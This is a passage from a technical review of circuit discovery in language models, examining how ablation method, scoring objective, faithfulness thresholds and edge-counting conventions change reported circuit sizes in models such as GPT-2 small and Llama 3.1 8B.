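Makou and colleagues also swapped the model's internal state at the last token between prompts, both within the same band and across different bands. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the prompt that supplied the state at least 94% of the time in both cases. They regard this as causal evidence that the bands are interchangeable. But the swaps worked best late in the network, at layer 23 of 24 in one model. By then the state may already contain the answer, so the result shows that the model stores answers in the same form for all bands, but is weaker evidence about how the model found them.

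To check whether these tests could have detected separate mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy a token from the prompt when given one cue, and ignore the prompt and use a memorised table when given another. In the six models where separate ablations had confirmed that the rules relied on different components, circuits found for one rule did not help with the other.

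This control shows that the tests can distinguish mechanisms that do different jobs. The two rules give different answers to the same prompt, so a circuit for one should fail on the other. The control does not show that the tests can distinguish two mechanisms that do the same job, since two separate circuits that both copied correctly would pass a transfer test, just as circuits A and B both pass on IOI.

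The title *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is therefore stronger than the evidence. Makou and colleagues say their results directly support the claims that searches are unstable and circuits are not unique, but do not rule out separate pathways inside the model. They also never tested a pair as different as A and B. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.37 share 54% of their edges, whereas A shares 8% of its edges with B.

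Both papers support the narrower claim that a difference in edges is weak evidence of a difference in mechanism. To establish two mechanisms, we would need to show that the circuits work through different intermediate steps, or that the full model still works when either circuit is removed and fails only when both are removed. Chen and colleagues' removal results do not meet the second condition, because the model fails when circuit A alone is removed.

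### One circuit made from several mechanisms

The opposite mistake is to see one mechanism where there are several. Most searches average each edge's score over a whole set of prompts. If the model handles a share p of the prompts by one mechanism and the rest by another, edge e receives

$$\bar{a}_e = p\,a_e^{(1)} + (1-p)\,a_e^{(2)}$$

where the two terms on the right contain its average scores under each mechanism. An edge worth 1 logit to a mechanism that handles 5% of the prompts gets a score of 0.05, so it ranks below an edge worth 0.1 logits on every prompt. An edge that helps on half the prompts and does equal harm on the other half gets a score of 0. The resulting circuit may leave out a rare mechanism and still have high average faithfulness.

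*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrates the problem by mixing two tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found one circuit for addition and another for entity binding, where the prompt lists which object is in each box and the model names the object in a given box. They then found a third circuit using an equal mix of prompts from both tasks. Each circuit had 5% of the model's edges.

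| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit performs at least as well as both because it is largely a combination of the two. About 28% of its edges appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. That it combines two circuits cannot be seen from its faithfulness alone.

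The experiment fixed the circuit size at 5%, which is tens of thousands of edges in this model. A circuit that large may have had room for both mechanisms. As with the mixed subject–verb templates, a full error curve would probably rise more slowly for the mixture than for either task alone.

To test whether the same thing can happen within a single task, the researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two in an IOI sentence. They then checked whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction only for 86, and in neither for 7.

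The seven failures are the best evidence for different mechanisms. The 86 one-way cases are ambiguous, because a circuit for a harder variant of a task may contain everything needed for an easier one, as a circuit for adding three numbers might also add two. For entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found using questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer weakened gradually as the positions grew further apart, which fits a partly shared mechanism better than two separate ones.

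Overlap poorly predicted which circuits would transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that did not transfer. This agrees with Makou and colleagues, who found that overlap and transfer are nearly uncorrelated within a model.

### Comparing circuits for single prompts

One way to avoid averaging over different mechanisms is to find a circuit for each prompt. As Makou and colleagues report, Franco and colleagues (2026) did this for IOI in three models and found that the circuits form families that depend on the prompt's wording. They also found that a head can keep its overall role across families while the signals it carries change, so two prompts can have similar circuits with different signals passing along the edges.

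The amount of overlap between single-prompt circuits is hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose every circuit has 1,000 edges, of which 600 are common to all prompts and 400 are chosen at random to fill the search's edge budget. Any two circuits will share about 43% of their combined edges, even though the same 600 edges produce the prediction on every prompt. Circuits that use different edges for different prompts could also have an overlap of 43%.

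We can separate these cases by counting how often each edge appears. In the invented example, the 600 common edges appear in every circuit, and each of the other edges appears in about 1% of them. If the prompts fell into several families, we would see groups of edges that appear together on some prompts and are absent on others. High overlap needs a similar check, because almost every prompt may require the same few edges near the input, whatever the model does afterwards.

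*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* looks for such groups automatically. It scores every edge separately for each prompt, keeps the top edges that account for 99% of the total score, and clusters prompts with similar edges. Applied to a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts in GPT-2 small, the method produced seven clusters, none of which contained prompts from both tasks.

The method was less reliable within a task. It mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. In four of these pairs, different clusters also produced circuits that clearly worked on different variants, compared with two pairs when the researchers divided the prompts at random. For the other 129 pairs, circuits from the clusters were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups, so clustering by edge scores seems to detect only the clearest differences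 between mechanisms.

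## How ablation, scoring and cut-off change the apparent circuit size

Even with the same model, task and prompts, the size of a circuit depends on three choices by the experimenter: what values the ablated edges carry, how to score the output, and what score is high enough. Any of these can change the number of edges considerably, and the cut-off score can change which of two models appears more localised.

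### What the ablated edges carry

An ablated edge still carries a value, and the rest of the model can use any information in it. Suppose that a component sends two signals along an edge. The first marks the next word as a name and equals 6 on every IOI prompt. The second favours one of the two names. It equals +3 when the answer is Mary and −3 when the answer is John, and the two answers are equally common. On a prompt whose answer is Mary, the edge would carry these values:

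| Replacement | First signal (a name comes next) | Second signal (Mary over John) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +3 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 6 | 0 |
| Value from a prompt with the names swapped | 6 | −3 |
| Learned constant | about 6 | about 0 |
| Most damaging value from any IOI prompt | 6 | −3 |

Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024, uses a learned constant as the replacement value, trained so that ablating the edge does as little harm as possible. Mueller and colleagues report that Li and Janson claim two advantages for this constant: it does less harm than a mean and, unlike a value from a corrupted prompt, it does not depend on the prompt being tested.

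In this example, only zeros remove the first signal, so a circuit tested with zeros has to include the edges that supply it. The other replacements supply that signal even when those edges are ablated. Means and learned constants can also leak part of the answer if the prompts are unbalanced. If Mary were the answer on 80% of them, the mean of the second signal would be 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = +1.8, and the ablated edge would help the circuit on most prompts. A value from a swapped prompt pushes the model towards John, which the circuit has to overcome.

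Adversarially chosen values test how a circuit performs in the worst case. With thousands of edges, the experimenter has to search for the prompts that most reduce its performance. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, cite a 2024 paper by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso as evidence that even circuits with good average scores can disagree substantially with the model on individual inputs.

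Miller and colleagues argued in 2024 that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. Zero ablation is appropriate if the IOI circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation is appropriate if the circuit only needs to explain which name the model outputs. On this view, a set of prompts has no single best circuit until someone specifies the ablation.

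Chen and colleagues measured how the choice of ablation changes the size of the circuits found by ACDC, which removes an edge if doing so raises the KL divergence by less than a set threshold. At the same threshold on IOI, ACDC kept an average of 353 edges when the removed edges carried values from a corrupted prompt, and 2,195 when they carried zeros. The larger circuits were also slightly less accurate (87.5% compared with 90.8%).

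These are the sizes of the circuits ACDC found, so the smallest possible circuits might not differ by a factor of six. Chen and colleagues' other search also set ablated edges to zero and found IOI circuits of about 930 edges with 99.6% accuracy. ACDC probably keeps more edges partly because it tries to preserve the whole output distribution, and setting edges to zero can disturb much more of that distribution than the part that decides between the two names.

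The choice of corrupted prompt matters too. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name. The corrupted prompt also sets the zero point of the faithfulness scale. Suppose that the intact model has a logit difference of 3.6 and a circuit has 2.7. If the corrupted prompt contains a third name and scores 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 2.7 / 3.6 = 0.75. If the corrupted prompt swaps the names and scores −3.6, faithfulness is

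$$F = \frac{2.7 - (-3.6)}{3.6 - (-3.6)} = \frac{6.3}{7.2} = 0.875$$

With a threshold of 85%, the same output fails on the first scale and passes on the second. In a real experiment, the swapped prompt would also lower the circuit's output, so the net effect could be a higher or lower score.

Zhang and colleagues tested several published and automatically found circuits with three kinds of replacement. The faithfulness of the manual IOI circuit was 0.96 with means, 0.91 with learned constants and 0.64 with values from prompts that contain three different names. Circuits of about 260 edges that they found with Edge Pruning, a method that learns which edges to keep, scored 1.49, 0.97 and 1.00. The manual circuit therefore matched the model more closely than the Edge Pruning circuits did with means, but less closely with the other two replacements. The score also depends on what is ablated.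 Miller and colleagues found that the manual circuit's recovery rose from 87% to about 150% when they ablated the edges outside it instead of the heads.

A ranking can also look poor because the experimenter made it with one kind of ablation and tested it with another. Mueller and colleagues used plain EAP to rank GPT-2's edges for IOI, with replacement values that were taken from corrupted prompts, means or learned constants. They then tested every circuit with values from corrupted prompts. The area between the curve and full recovery was 0.03 for the ranking based on corrupted prompts, 0.28 for means and 0.29 for learned constants, compared with 0.75 for random rankings. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, the three rankings were much closer, at 0.16, 0.19 and 0.15.

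The advantage in GPT-2 is probably due in part to using the same ablation twice. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to perform IOI with a known circuit, and measured how well each ranking separated that circuit's edges from the others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking based on means scored 0.78, the one based on learned constants 0.77, and the one based on corrupted prompts 0.73. The corrupted-prompt ranking, which looked best in GPT-2, was slightly worse than the other two at finding edges known to matter.

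Miller and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in early tests of ACDC on small transformers compiled from known programs. Its developers defined the correct circuits by replacing activations with zeros, but searched for them by replacing activations with values from other prompts. Some of the information that the programs need is the same on every prompt, so these values left it in place, and the search could remove the edges that carry it without affecting the output. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both steps, ACDC and two competing methods recovered the correct circuits perfectly.

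### Matching the answer or the whole distribution

Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI and the docstring task with each of two training objectives. One was to match the model's full output distribution, measured by KL divergence, and the other was to give the right answer.

| Task | Objective | Average number of edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Full distribution | 499 | 96.95% |
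| IOI | Right answer | 320 | 98.65% |
| Docstring | Full distribution | 3,428 | 88.25% |
| Docstring | Right answer | 1,749 | 99.75% |

Circuits that had to match the model's output distribution needed 56% more edges on IOI, and almost twice as many on docstrings, as circuits that only had to answer correctly. The larger circuits also gave the right answer less often. This makes sense if some of the extra edges work against the right answer in the intact model, because a circuit needs those edges to match the model but answers correctly more often without them.

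Which figure to use depends on what we want to explain. The 320 figure is more relevant to how few edges can perform IOI, while 499 is closer to how few reproduce the model's next-token prediction, although neither figure is a minimum. A paper that reports a small circuit after training on the right answer has shown that few edges can do the task, which is easier than showing that few edges carry the prediction.

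### Dividing by a small gap

Faithfulness becomes unstable when the gap between the clean and corrupted scores is small. Averaging over many prompts helps, but the result depends on whether the experimenter averages the scores before or after dividing by that gap.

A circuit's score can depend on whether recovery is calculated from totals or averaged across prompts. Suppose corruption makes the model lose 4 logits on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and a circuit recovers 3.6 logits on the first and 0.5 on the second. Dividing the totals gives 4.1 / 4.1 = 1.0, apparently perfect recovery. Dividing on each prompt first gives 0.9 and 5.0, which average to 2.95. Miller and colleagues found that this choice substantially changes the result for the manual IOI circuit, which had a recovery of over 10,000% on some prompts.

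An experimenter who wants a circuit for a single question has nothing to average over. Wu and Barez ran into this problem on MMLU, where the gap can even be negative. Their corrupted prompt removes the cue that points to the right answer, but a model may favour that answer anyway, perhaps because it prefers a certain position in the list. On one marketing question, the intact model's score was 0.17 and the corrupted score was 0.39. A circuit of 250,000 edges scored 0.09, so its faithfulness was

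$$F = \frac{0.09 - 0.39}{0.17 - 0.39}$$

Wu and Barez report F as 1.32 (the rounded scores here give 1.36). A value above 1 normally means the circuit outperforms the model. Here the circuit did worse than the model did on either prompt, and F exceeds 1 only because the numerator and denominator are both negative.

Their repair is the capped score from their best-of-N experiments, which they call normalised deviation faithfulness:

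$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{circuit})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupted})}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

This gives the marketing circuit a score of 0.68, meaning that its distance from the model is about a third of the gap. The score limits the weight of extreme values and prevents opposite errors from cancelling. For example, two circuits with F = 0.5 and F = 1.5 have a perfect average F of 1, but each has an NDF of 0.5.

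However, the bounded score still divides by the gap. If a circuit's score differs from the model's by 0.14, its NDF is 0.83 when the gap is 0.8 and 0 when the gap is 0.12, as it was on another of the marketing questions. Overshooting and undershooting both lower the bounded score, so random variation around F = 1 can only reduce the average. A curve of bounded scores may therefore level off below 1 even if the circuits match the model on average.

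### Two areas and two ways to rank edges

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, avoids choosing a single circuit size by summarising the whole curve. It uses two measures, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit–model distance (CMD):

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(s)\,ds \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - F(s)|\,ds$$

Here s is the share of edges in the circuit. A higher CPR is better, and a method achieves it by finding edges that help the task. A lower CMD is better, and a method achieves it by matching the model, including the edges that hinder the task.

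Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) explain in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that MIB also ranks edges differently for the two measures. It ranks them by signed score for CPR, which puts the most harmful edges last, and by absolute score for CMD, which puts strongly harmful edges early.

The push-and-pull model, with its five strong helpers, hundred weak opponents and 895 idle components, shows how much this matters. Both orders begin with the five helpers, which bring F to 2. The absolute order then adds the opponents, and F returns to 1 by the 105th component. The signed order adds the idle components first, so F stays at 2 until 90% of the model is in the circuit. With components in place of edges, the areas are as follows:

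| Order | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 1.95 | 0.95 |
| Absolute | 1.05 | 0.05 |

The signed order is better by the first measure and much worse by the second, although both orders start with the same five components. CPRs are also high in real models. With the usual method, Nikankin and colleagues obtained 2.5 for IOI in GPT-2 small and 5.6 in Gemma-2 2B, a Google model. CPR is the average of F across the axis, so the Gemma circuits recovered, on average, more than five times what corruption removed. We can learn little from such a value about how few edges reproduce the model's own behaviour.

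Ranking edges by absolute score can admit too many harmful edges when the circuit is small, and Elimadi suspects this happened for IOI. Nikankin and colleagues first filled a fixed share of the budget with the highest positive scores, then ranked the remaining edges by absolute score. This reduced CMD for IOI in GPT-2 from 0.041 to 0.022 on the validation prompts, but it helped in only three of six combinations of model and task and hurt in the other three.

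The sign of an edge's score can also be unreliable. When Nikankin and colleagues recalculated the scores on ten resampled sets of prompts, 9.1% of GPT-2's edges for IOI had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others, excluding edges whose average score was almost zero. They also replaced the usual step-by-step construction with an optimiser that finds the connected circuit with the highest total score. The resulting circuits had much higher totals but were hardly more faithful. They attribute this to inaccurate scores, though interactions between edges could have the same effect.

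CPR and CMD are also poor measures of how small a circuit is, because they give every percentage point of edges the same weight. Half of each area comes from circuits with more than half of the model's edges, and only 2% comes from circuits with fewer than 2% of them. For GPT-2 small, a curve that stays at 0 up to 1,000 edges and then jumps to 1 has a CMD of about 0.03. A curve that reaches 0.94 almost immediately and stays there scores twice as badly, with a CMD of 0.06.

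### Two models that change places

The choice of cut-off also matters, because if two models' curves cross, the model that needs fewer edges below the crossing needs more above it. This happens with two of the toy models. The long-tail model needs five components to recover 30% of the margin and 473 to recover 90%, while the all-or-nothing model needs ten in both cases.

Elimadi found a similar reversal in two versions of GPT-2 small. The standard version is the one behind the curve for IOI discussed at the outset. The robust version started from the same weights and saw the same billion tokens in the same order, but Elimadi also trained it to withstand an attack. In ten small steps, the attack changes the vectors for the input tokens in whatever direction most increases the prediction error. Each token's change can be at most a tenth of the average vector's length. The training loss gave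 equal weight to the original text and the attacked text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attacked}}$$

After training, the attack raised the standard model's loss by 1.64 nats and the robust model's by only 0.36. The two models had almost the same accuracy on IOI, at 99.6% and 99.4%. Elimadi ranked the edges of both models with EAP-IG and recorded the first tested circuit size at which faithfulness reached each threshold.

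| Faithfulness threshold | Edges, standard model | Edges, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At a 70% cut-off the standard model looks more localised, at 85% the two models look equally localised, and at 95% the robust model needs an eighth as many edges as the standard one. The curves cross between 512 edges, where the standard model leads 0.73 to 0.61, and 1,000 edges, where the robust model leads 0.91 to 0.87.

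Above the crossing, the standard model's faithfulness rises only from 0.87 at 1,000 edges to 0.91 at 8,000, so raising the threshold by four percentage points makes the circuit eight times larger. With 200 prompts, differences of a point or two could easily be noise, so the exact circuit sizes in this range are unreliable. The standard model still clearly needs many more edges to recover the last tenth of its score.

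The table is less reliable at the 70% end. Elimadi tested sizes that roughly double, so each entry means only that the crossing lies between that size and the previous one. At 70%, the standard model's crossing is between 256 and 512 edges and the robust model's is between 512 and 1,000. Linear interpolation would put them at about 490 and 660, a much smaller difference than in the table. In a second pair of models, trained on a different collection of web text, the order at 70% was reversed, and the standard model needed 1,000 edges while the robust one needed 512.

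The robust model's advantage at high thresholds is more consistent. Elimadi trained six robust versions with attacks of different strengths and weights, and all six reached 90% with at most 2,000 edges and 95% with 2,000. In the second pair, the robust model needed 1,000 edges for 90% and 2,000 for 95%, while the standard model needed 4,000 and 8,000.

However, the eightfold difference at 95% faithfulness depends on measuring circuit size where the curve first reaches that threshold. The robust model's faithfulness is 0.97 at 2,000 edges, falls to 0.92 at 4,000, and returns to 0.98 at 8,000. If faithfulness has to stay above 95% as the circuit grows, the robust model needs 8,000 edges and the standard model needs 16,000, a twofold difference. At 90%, the difference is fourfold under either rule.

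Elimadi argues that a set of edges with faithfulness below 85% does not reproduce the behaviour well enough to be a circuit, and so avoids calling the result at 70% a comparison of circuits. If we accept that rule, the robust model is never less localised than the other model. But the rule is a convention, and other researchers draw conclusions from circuits that recover much less. For example, Wu and Barez's best-known result concerns circuits that recover about 60%.

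Using the area under the curve avoids choosing a threshold but requires choosing a scale for the axis. Elimadi calculated the area with the number of edges on a logarithmic scale, where the highest possible value is about 10.4. The standard model did better, scoring 0.87 to the robust model's 0.60. Circuits of up to 512 edges take up 60% of that axis, and none of them reaches 75% faithfulness.

On a linear axis, the same circuits take up only 1.6% of the axis. With Elimadi's values for F, the area between the curve and full recovery is about 0.056 for the standard model and 0.036 for the robust one. A smaller area is better here, so the robust model scores better. The two areas rank the models differently for the same reason the thresholds do, since one mostly weights the part of the curve below the crossing and the other mostly weights the part above it.

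How the circuits are built can matter more than the difference between the models. When Elimadi required every circuit to be connected, the logarithmic area for IOI rose by 0.81, three times the gap between the two models.

All this evidence comes from one small model, one kind of attack and one task on which the models perform equally well. Elimadi also tested greater-than, and there too the robust model reached 95% first, with 2,000 edges compared with 8,000. But it was noticeably worse at the task, giving valid years 0.44 more probability than invalid ones, compared with 0.67 for the standard model. Its smaller circuit could therefore reflect weaker behaviour. The experiment shows that a claim about which of two models is more localised needs a stated threshold, but we can't tell from it how often other pairs of models would change places.

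### Right answers and errors

A high threshold doesn't guarantee that a circuit reproduces the model's individual predictions. Zhang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, which chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. They kept all 884, sampled 10,000 of the prompts that the model got right, and measured how often each circuit made the same choice as the model in each group.

| Circuit | Ablation | Faithfulness | Agreement on right answers | Agreement on errors |
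|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | Mean | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| | Corrupted prompt | 0.64 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | Mean | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| | Corrupted prompt | 0.89 | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | Mean | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| | Corrupted prompt | 0.91 | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | Mean | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| | Corrupted prompt | 1.00 | 93.7% | 17.6% |

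There are only two possible names, so a coin toss would match half of the model's errors. Most of the circuits do worse because they tend to predict the correct name even when the model doesn't. Errors make up less than 1% of the prompts, so these mismatches barely affect average agreement. A circuit that always predicted the correct name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time while reproducing none of its errors.

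The three automatic methods searched for circuits that matched the model's full output distribution, including on prompts the model got wrong. But a circuit can come close to that distribution on average without reproducing the model's rare errors. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on right answers.

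The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain why circuits match a model's errors less often than its right answers. On ARC-Challenge, a collection of difficult school science questions, Gemma-2 2B wrongly answered 38% of the questions used to find its circuits. A circuit with 1% of the edges still matched 80.3% of the right answers but only 54.4% of the errors.

Part of the gap may arise because models are less certain when they are wrong. If two options have nearly equal logits, a small disturbance can change the model's choice, whether or not it was right. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with right answers on which the model's lead was equally small. For Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, a circuit with 2% of the edges matched 80.0% of all right answers, 54.9% of errors and only 46.7% of right answers with a small lead, so uncertainty could explain the whole gap there. On IOI,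 the gap remained for every circuit in the table.

A circuit can match a larger share of a model's errors than of its right answers. On the docstring task, a 500-edge EAP-IG circuit tested with mean ablation matched 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its right answers. Its faithfulness was 0.65, while the manual docstring circuit had a faithfulness of 1.02 but matched 35.8% of the errors.

To find out what the manual IOI circuit lacks, Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads that would restore the model's errors when added at particular positions in the sentence. They selected 63 combinations of head and position and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. The additions raised the circuit's agreement with the model from 14% to 75% on the prompts the model got wrong, and lowered it only from 99.3% to 98.9% on those it got right. Similar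 random additions raised agreement on errors to 41% at most. Shifting the circuit's output towards the repeated name, by enough to lower agreement on right answers equally, raised agreement on errors to 20%.

The larger circuit reproduced 137 errors that the manual one had missed, and many of them depended on the object in the sentence. In a prompt about giving someone a bone, for example, the added heads pass on information about the word "bone", which affects how later heads choose between the names. Zhang and colleagues replaced this information with what the heads would have carried if the object had been a snack. The circuit then switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. The object doesn't determine who received it, so a circuit without this influence could still perform IOI almost perfectly.

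## What an edge count measures and what it leaves out

Circuit size also depends on what the researcher counts as an edge. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by the usual count. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) represents the same model as a graph of 2,041 edges, and for a few checks uses a graph of 325. A circuit of 300 edges would be 1% of the largest graph, 15% of the middle one and nearly all of the smallest.

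### Four graphs of one model

The totals differ because we can treat an attention layer as one component or divide it into many.

| How the graph divides attention | Edges into attention | Edges into MLPs | Edges into the output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each layer is one component | 144 | 156 | 25 | 325 |
| Heads write separately but share one input per layer | 870 | 1,014 | 157 | 2,041 |
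| Heads also read separately | 10,440 | 1,014 | 157 | 11,611 |
| Each head has query, key and value inputs | 31,320 | 1,014 | 157 | 32,491 |

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, use the convention in the last row, as do most of the researchers discussed so far. Each layer has 12 heads with three inputs each, or 36 inputs. In layer l, counting from zero, every input can receive the token embeddings and the outputs of 13 components from each earlier layer. The number of edges into attention is therefore

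$$36\sum_{l=0}^{11}(1+13l) = 36 \times 870 = 31{,}320$$

Senthil Kumar's main graph treats the 36 inputs of a layer as one, which leaves 870 edges. Most of the difference from the usual total comes from connections between heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) counts 28,512 possible edges from one GPT-2 head to another, which is 88% of the usual total.

A graph can also contain a separate copy of every component for each token. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses such a graph, which gives GPT-2 small about 593,000 edges on one version of IOI. This total grows with prompt length, so the same model has a different number of edges on different tasks.

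There is no fixed rate for converting a count from one graph to another, because the rate depends on what the edges connect.

| Connection | 325-edge graph | 2,041-edge graph | 32,491-edge graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| One MLP to a later MLP | 1 (0.31%) | 1 (0.05%) | 1 (0.003%) |
| One MLP to a later attention layer | 1 (0.31%) | 1 (0.05%) | 36 (0.11%) |
| One attention layer to a later one | 1 (0.31%) | 12 (0.59%) | 432 (1.33%) |

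A connection between two MLPs makes up a hundredth as much of the edge count in the finest graph as in the coarsest, while a connection between two attention layers makes up more than four times as much. A circuit that relies mainly on MLPs therefore tends to look small in the usual graph.

Senthil Kumar's method, which retrains the model to shrink the circuit, kept 58 of 2,041 edges for IOI in one graph and 13 of 325 in the other. The 13-edge circuit is smaller by raw count but is a larger share of its graph's edges, at 4.0% compared with 2.8%. The two circuits come from separate training runs, so part of the difference may not be due to the graph.

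Percentages are also misleading when comparing models of different sizes, because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model for writing code, has 3.88 million edges. Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits with 0.04% of those edges that matched the model's performance on true-or-false logic expressions. That is about 1,550 edges, which would be 4.8% of the edges in GPT-2 small.

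A coarse graph also limits which circuits a search can find. The three-edge IOI circuit uses only the value input of one head in layer 10. In Senthil Kumar's graph, the edge from the first MLP to that layer would supply the queries, keys and values of all twelve heads, which might change which words the head attends to. Punzo and colleagues merge connections into groups and rank them by total absolute score. This restricts the search less, but if only the value edge in a group matters, the circuit still has to include the query and key edges.

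### Weighting an edge by how much it carries

Even in the finest of these graphs, an edge into an MLP counts as one edge no matter how many of the MLP's neurons are needed. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and about 4.7 million weights. If two circuits have identical edges, one might need three of those neurons and the other all of them. Detecting this difference requires searching inside the components. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) does this on GPT-2 small with the full version of DiscoGP, which learns which individual weights to keep as well as which edges.

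Mueller and colleagues needed a measure of size for MIB that would cover circuits made of edges, whole components or parts of components. They treat keeping a component as keeping all its outgoing edges. If a circuit keeps only part of a component's output, each of those edges counts as the same fraction of an edge. This gives the weighted edge count

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C}\frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

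where N_u is the set of entries in the output vector of component u, and N_C is the set of entries that the circuit keeps. Mueller and colleagues call these entries neurons, but they mean the entries of any hidden vector, not just the neurons inside an MLP.

Output vectors in GPT-2 small have 768 entries. Suppose a circuit keeps 192 entries of one MLP's output on each of 40 edges, and the whole output of one head on each of 5 edges. Its size is 40 × 192/768 + 5 × 1 = 15, whereas an ordinary edge count would be 45.

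Early components add more to an edge count than late ones. The first MLP has 408 outgoing edges and a head in the last layer has two, so keeping the whole first MLP adds 17 times as many edges as keeping all twelve heads in the last layer. Mueller and colleagues think this is why methods that select whole components do badly on their benchmark. On IOI in GPT-2, the area between the curve and full recovery was 0.24 when they selected components with integrated gradients, and 0.03 when they selected edges.

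The weighted count covers what a component sends, but not how many neurons inside the next component use it. The count also depends on the coordinates used to write the signal. If a signal has equal weight on all 768 entries, its edge counts in full. If we rotated the coordinates so that the signal lay on a single entry, the edge would count as 1/768, even though the model would compute the same thing.

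### Subject–verb agreement in 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues measured how much the choice of coordinates matters in Llama 3.1 8B. At each token, an MLP in this model computes 14,336 neuron activations, then mixes them into an output vector of 4,096 entries, which it adds to the residual stream. The researchers built some circuits from neuron activations and others from output entries.

The task was subject–verb agreement in four kinds of sentence. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". The study used 300 pairs of sentences to score the units and 40 others to test the circuits. It counted the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. Nodes outside the circuit were set to their average values.

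At similar faithfulness, the neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller, and results were similar in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In Llama, activations also gave the smallest circuits when Arora and colleagues scored the nodes without corrupted prompts and when they replaced ablated values with zeros.

Their proposed explanation is that an MLP applies its activation function to each neuron separately, which encourages useful information to align with individual neurons. Nothing comparable encourages it to align with individual output entries. A single neuron that writes equally to all 4,096 output entries is one node in a circuit made of neurons but thousands of nodes in a circuit made of output entries.

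A better attribution method made the circuits smaller still. Integrated gradients took ten backward passes and still gave larger circuits for neurons than for learned features. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which takes one backward pass through a simplified copy of the model. The copy fixes the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of each activation function at their values for the current prompt. They used the copy only to score the neurons and tested the circuits in the original model.

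RelP also corrects for double counting. In Llama's MLPs, a neuron's activation is a product of two quantities that both depend on the input. If y = 3x · 2x and x = 1, then y is 6, but the input times the gradient is 12. RelP halves the gradient at each such product, so the scores add up to the output.

With about 200 neurons, a very small share of the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons Llama has at each token, the RelP circuits had nearly perfect faithfulness. The model without those neurons recovered almost none of the score. RelP made much less difference for circuits built from whole heads and MLPs. On MIB's tasks in Llama 3.1, the average area between its curve and full recovery was 0.08, the same as for plain EAP.

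The same computation looks concentrated if we count neurons and spread out if we count output entries. Counting layers reverses this, because the highest-scoring neurons are spread fairly evenly through the model's depth, while the highest-scoring output entries are mostly in the last two layers.

The figure of 200 also excludes connections and the attention heads that move information between tokens, because it counts only MLP neurons. In a separate test, Arora and colleagues ranked the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, up to 500,000 per example, and needed about 100,000 of them to reach 80% faithfulness. Two hundred neurons can have at most 19,900 connections among themselves, so the ranking was probably far from optimal, although the two tests are not directly comparable.

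A few neurons can control a prediction even when many contribute to it. Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found 257 neurons with high attribution. They sorted 23 of these by hand into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for naming a capital. Strengthening, weakening or reversing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of its capital. This is good evidence that the neuron matters, but not that it is sufficient, because the rest of the model was still running.

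### Learned features and their error terms

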